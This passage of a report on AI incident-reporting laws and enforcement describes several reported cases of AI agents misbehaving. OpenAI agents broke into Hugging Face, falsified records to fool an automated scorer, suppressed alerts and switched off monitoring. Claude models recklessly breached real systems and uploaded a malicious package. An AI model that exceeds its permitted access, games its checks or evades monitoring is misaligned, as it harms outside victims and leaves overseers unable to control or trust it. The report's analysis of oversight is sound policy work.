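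The regulation protects reporters through legal rules rather than by keeping their reports from the regulator. Authorities may not record personal details in the national database. They generally may not bring proceedings over an unintentional breach that they know of only from a report, and employers may not punish staff for what they report. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk, and it does not override national criminal law. Each country must have a body to which employees can complain if someone breaks these rules.

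Reynard thought that compulsory schemes produce more reports but more superficial ones, because people doubt how the authorities will use them. Aerossurance's *NASA ASRS at 40 and the Continued Challenge of Timeliness* notes that Charles Billings, one of the founders of ASRS, also opposed compulsory reporting. The number of reports in Europe cannot show whether they were right, because staff who distrust the authorities still have to file something. Britain kept the regulation after leaving the EU, but it also still has an independent confidential scheme, which dates from 1982, so presumably some people there still prefer not to tell their employer or the regulator.

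The European rules would have made a case like Southwest's harder to hide. An airline that finds a safety risk in a report must send the authority its first analysis and planned action within 30 days, and in principle its final analysis within three months. The authority must copy reports to a central European database that other countries' authorities can consult, so a friendly supervisor would not be the only official with access to them. That supervisor could still accept a weak analysis, and foreign officials have little reason to look for it among all the other reports. Passengers would be no better informed than in America, because the public sees only a yearly safety review that leaves out the companies' names.

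## Reporting AI incidents to regulators

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that make AI developers report certain incidents to a government. As in Europe's aviation scheme, the authority learns which company the report is about. But airlines must report events that could have led to an accident, while AI developers mostly have to report only incidents that have caused serious harm.

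### Who must report, and what

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers whose models needed more than 10^26 computing operations to train, which in practice means a handful of companies. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that they must report:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and this leads to death or injury.
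2. A "catastrophic risk" comes true. For example, a model helps to make a biological weapon or carries out a cyberattack unsupervised, and the incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers an injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

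New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that a late amendment brought it closer to California's law, and the two now share a definition of a critical safety incident. The main difference is that New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) adds that a similar Illinois law, which takes effect the same day, also requires independent audits.

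The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents from developers of the most powerful general-purpose models (Article 55) and from providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants (Article 73). Sidhu and colleagues set out the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers a single death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment, including damage well below $1 billion.

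Article 55 requires developers to report "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code, while Meta refused. Article 73 sets its own deadlines, but it has little to apply to yet because European lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules until at least December 2027.

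| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the state's financial regulator | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours in urgent cases | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
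| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Can the public request the report? | No | No | Generally confidential |

In both American states, only the government can sue a developer for failing to report, and the penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

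### Reports from the public and from staff

Members of the public can report too. California's emergency office, Cal OES, links to a portal for both developers and the public on its web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. SB 53 requires the office to review developers' reports but only permits it to review reports from anyone else. New York's final text appears to follow California's on this point. In the EU, anyone who suspects a breach of the AI Act can complain to a national authority.

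SB 53 protects staff more narrowly. Its special protection covers employees whose job includes dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. They can report this to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

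The list of protected recipients leaves out journalists and outside evaluators. Korbak says that OpenAI dismissed him over how he talked to METR, an outside evaluator, and those conversations would not be protected. He would have a stronger claim if he had taken the same concerns to the attorney general.

New York and the EU rely more on general law. The original RAISE bill aimed to ban the firing of employees who flag risks, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and the state's labour law already protects workers in any industry who report a serious danger to public safety. EU countries must protect workers who report breaches of the AI Act, and the Commission opened an anonymous channel for them in November 2025.

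### An attack that nobody had to report

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI apparently had no duty to tell California about it. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had reached much the same view in July. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. The agents had arguably deceived OpenAI, and the test they were taking was designed to measure hacking skill, not to provoke deception. But a court would also have to find that the attack showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, which the two lawyers thought would be hardest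 to establish.

Outside investigators later found that agents had falsified records, apparently to fool an automated scorer rather than people. This finding could support either side. OpenAI would also have had to decide whether to report the incident within 15 days of discovering it, well before the investigators finished.

Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that officials need a report to work out whether a model was deceptive or dangerous, but the law requires a developer to report only if it already knows this. They want developers to report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or expose security failures. The initial report could be brief, and officials could then demand more detail about the events that worried them.

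A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The office is far from being overwhelmed by minor reports, though a small office could be. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said that none of the companies had met the reporting thresholds when the law passed, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with it.

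Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, says that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024 after OpenAI and others opposed it. Newsom's office replied that he had signed SB 53 and that the state could update it as threats changed.

OpenAI now wants California to strengthen SB 53, a law that the company had opposed, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the proposal, which would make developers monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack closely fits this description. The rule would require little change from OpenAI, which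 had already tightened its own monitoring, and it would also bind OpenAI's competitors. However, the quoted passage does not mention reporting such incidents to the state.

### Why a company would report itself

Even when the law clearly applies, a developer may be the only party that knows what happened. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell explained when a wrongdoer will come forward. A company that stays silent pays a penalty only if the authorities catch it, so its expected cost is the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. A company that weighs only money will report if reporting costs less than that.

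Authorities can reward confession with a lower penalty and still not encourage misconduct. If a violation carries a $1 million penalty and the authorities catch one violator in four, a company that stays silent pays $250,000 on average. If the authorities charge $249,000 for a confessed violation, the company will choose to confess. The average penalty barely changes, so companies have almost no added reason to break the rules, and investigators don't have to look for those that confess.

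Under SB 53, a developer pays no penalty merely for reporting an incident. Reporting still costs money because lawyers have to prepare the report, staff have to answer questions, and the state may use the information in a lawsuit. Suppose these costs total $200,000. The table shows the average cost of staying silent if the state would find out anyway in 5% or 50% of cases. It assumes the highest penalty and, for the EU, a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion.

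| Chance of detection | Silence under SB 53 | Silence under the EU's rules |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50,000 | $30 million |
| 50% | $500,000 | $300 million |

In a simplified example, a California developer with a 5% chance of being caught saves $150,000 on average by not reporting an incident. If the chance is 50%, it saves $300,000 on average by reporting. The two choices cost the same at 20%. Victims, outside testers, employees and members of the public can all raise the chance of detection, and raising it from 5% to 50% adds $450,000 to the average cost of silence. They don't have to send the state a complete account, because the attorney general needs only enough information to start asking questions.

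The penalties are tiny relative to the companies' value. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market in November 2026. For a company of that value, SB 53's highest penalty is equivalent to six cents for a household with $100,000. New York's $3 million penalty for a repeat violation, equivalent to about 17 cents, is not much more of a deterrent.

The penalty therefore hardly affects whether a developer reports an incident. The developer will worry much more about its customers, its investors and other lawsuits. If news of an incident cut Anthropic's market value by 0.1%, its shareholders would lose $1.75 billion. That gives the company a strong reason to keep quiet if it expects nobody to find out. If it expects somebody will, it has a strong reason to disclose the incident first, since a cover-up usually looks worse than a confession.

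The model also assumes that the company knows what it has done. OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible only after Hugging Face had announced the break-in, and said so publicly five days after the announcement. The 15-day reporting period under SB 53 begins when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that monitors its AI models poorly will have less to report. Arnold and Llerena warn of a similar problem with risk assessments. If companies have to report results only when they carry out an assessment, they can avoid reporting by not carrying one out.

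### Anthropic's disclosures

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where other programmers could have installed it. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover the incidents, so Anthropic's disclosures were voluntary.

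People disagreed about what to call the incidents. Engadget wrote that the models had broken out of their testing environments, as OpenAI's agents had. But Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, and a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet. On that account, the models had no barrier to break through, and the fault lay with whoever set up the tests.

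The misconfiguration explains how the models reached real systems, but not why they carried on once there was evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic accepted this in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), judging the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted that evidence and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

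The explanation a company gives for an incident affects who has to fix what. Engineers can correct a network setting in an afternoon, and a company that blames the setting can tell its customers that the problem is over. A model's recklessness comes from training and could reappear wherever else a model has access to real systems. Anthropic could have blamed only the network setting, but it chose the explanation that was worse for its reputation.

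The same assessment helps explain why California's SB 53 did not apply. The law's deception category requires a model to have deceived its developer, and Anthropic found that its models had hidden nothing. A model that openly breaks into a stranger's computer therefore falls outside the law if it injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage.

### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. The first is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents into other organisations' systems without permission. The second is that unsafe testing is a public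 nuisance, meaning that it harms or endangers a considerable number of people.

Neither claim depends on SB 53's reporting duty, and press accounts of the complaint mention no allegation that OpenAI failed to file a report. That fits what state officials said in August. California is using old, broad laws against conduct that its new AI law did not cover.

Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents. The figure comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this was more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK points out that these were not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been as serious as the Hugging Face attack, and others may have been agents posting messages where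 they should not have.

OpenAI reported the number of incidents to a state authority, but most of the details remain private. According to the complaint quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Nobody outside the state government can check whether OpenAI also reported any of the incidents to the emergency office, because those reports are confidential.

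OpenAI denies that it has been uncooperative. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He also listed steps the company had taken since July, including publishing its own technical report and having an independent one published. OpenAI had offered the METR and Redwood investigation to Congressman Casar in much the same way in August. This persuaded neither Casar nor Bonta. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta used OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including its October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

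The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, OpenAI's two named entities would owe $400,000 in total. But courts can count every misleading communication as a violation of this law. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 a violation. A penalty on that scale would do far more than SB 53 to make a developer careful about what it says.

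No court has ruled on the allegations yet, but the lawsuit may already be changing how other companies think about reporting. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a company that confesses has to end up better off than one that stays silent. OpenAI gave the state the figure of 80 incidents, and the state put it at the centre of the complaint. A competitor with 80 incidents of its own could conclude that it should count them less carefully. Bonta would presumably answer that OpenAI gave him little besides the number and that he is suing over the conduct, not the admission. He said in September that he was also examining Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that 15 states had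 joined in demanding information about the attack.

### Databases that need nobody's consent

Public databases can record AI incidents without a subpoena or the company's permission. The AI Incident Database covers alleged harm and near misses, and it ranks volunteers on a leaderboard to encourage them to submit more cases. The AI Incidents Monitor, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, finds cases by searching reputable news media, and its definition of an incident requires actual harm. An AI agent's failed break-in could therefore appear in the AI Incident Database but not in the OECD's count of incidents.

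No company can redact or delay these entries or choose their wording. But the databases could hold only those of OpenAI's 80 or more cases that the company, victims or outside researchers had made public.

Voluntary databases also contain little information about causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that they usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought. It gives the example of an OpenAI update in April 2025 that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. Even OpenAI had trouble explaining the behaviour, because it may have resulted from a combination of training changes that each looked harmless. An investigator would need the agent's activity logs, documents about how the developer built the system, and details of the tools the agent used.

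SB 53 requires a developer's incident report to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The emergency office could therefore receive a lawful report and know less about the cause than someone who had read a good newspaper article. It could still learn of incidents that no newspaper knew about. The office could also check developers' reports against the databases and ask why an injury recorded there was missing from the reports.

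### Secret reports and small offices

Reports that reach a regulator may go no further. California exempts them from its public records law. The state's emergency office and attorney general can share them with legislators, the governor and other agencies, but must first strongly consider the developer's trade secrets. CalMatters (2025) notes that even legislators may get redacted copies. New York's reports are also exempt, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

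California's legislature justified this on the grounds that reports might contain information that would threaten public safety or hinder the response to an incident. From 2027 the emergency office must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without the developers' names. NASA does something similar with pilots' reports, but thousands of pilots and many airlines contribute to its database. The AI summary will cover so few companies that officials will have to leave out nearly everything of interest to keep them anonymous.

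The secrecy extends to enforcement. In February 2026 the Midas Project, one of the nonprofits OpenAI had subpoenaed, accused the company of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards required by its own safety framework. OpenAI disputed this. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. That is normal practice for prosecutors, but as a result the public cannot tell whether the law has ever affected a developer.

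Arnold and Llerena argue for more openness, partly because most people able to analyse an AI incident work outside government. In the days after the Hugging Face attack, outside experts, academics and employees of rival companies publicly worked out which questions OpenAI still had to answer, work that an office with a few generalists could not have done alone.

New York's office is new and very small. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the appointment on 21 September, a little over three months before the law takes effect. The office is in the state's Department of Financial Services, which has long supervised banks. According to The Paypers, a new research centre at Binghamton University will support the office by evaluating AI systems and helping to review the companies' safety frameworks. The state's attorney general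 has also announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Regulators will have to recruit from a small group of experts whom AI companies also want. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, advises California on how to carry out SB 53. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, another went to the California emergency office that receives the incident reports, and a member of its advisory group now works at OpenAI. These moves don't show that the advice favoured the companies, and the emergency office gained someone who knows the subject. But the FAA also hired people who knew airlines, and one of its former inspectors later managed Southwest's disclosures to his old supervisor.

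### Federal bills that would displace state law

Congress could override these state duties, but senators voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI rules. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI, which Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) describes as a threat to SB 53. A president cannot repeal a state's law, so the order relies mainly on lawsuits and pressure over federal funding.

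The federal proposals since then differ in what they would put in its place. They include the Frontier Act, which would require testing, and Anthropic's draft bill. Another bill, introduced by Hawley and Blumenthal in September 2025, would fine a developer at least $1 million for each day it offered an advanced model without going through a government evaluation programme. A 30-day violation would therefore cost at least 30 times SB 53's highest penalty.

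Developers can fairly complain that an incident in which someone died could require one report within 72 hours, another within 15 days and a third to Brussels within ten days. Under SB 53, the emergency office can let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's, as long as it is at least as strict. Davis Polk notes that New York's office will be able to approve federal alternatives too. A federal law that set up one strict reporting system would save companies some paperwork without any loss to the public. But a law that cancelled the state duties and relied on the White House accord would let developers choose which incidents to report to any American official.

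### The same fault, sent to a developer or a regulator

The new laws are of limited use to the tester who found that an AI agent would pay thieves. If she reports the fault to the developer, its engineers can start work the same day, as OpenAI's did when CAISI reported the faults in ChatGPT Agent. If she uses California's portal, the emergency office does not have to review her report, because nobody has died and the thieves have stolen far less than $1 billion. SB 53 also gives the office no power to order the developer to fix the fault.

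A regulator has advantages over an outside evaluator once something has gone badly wrong. OpenAI limited what METR and Redwood could ask about the Hugging Face attack, but it could not limit the attorney general's questions. His investigation produced the figure of 80 incidents, which OpenAI had not published. If a company answers a subpoena with blog posts, he can ask a judge to enforce it, whereas an outside evaluator who gets the same answer can only object in her report.

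The tester had also found that the developer's website wrongly claimed its agent ignored hidden instructions. The developer can correct that sentence in a minute, and nobody will know how many customers relied on it. The tester would do better to send this finding to the attorney general. California's Unfair Competition Law applies to deceptive business practices whether or not anyone has died, and the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state's case against OpenAI also accuses the company of misleading the public.
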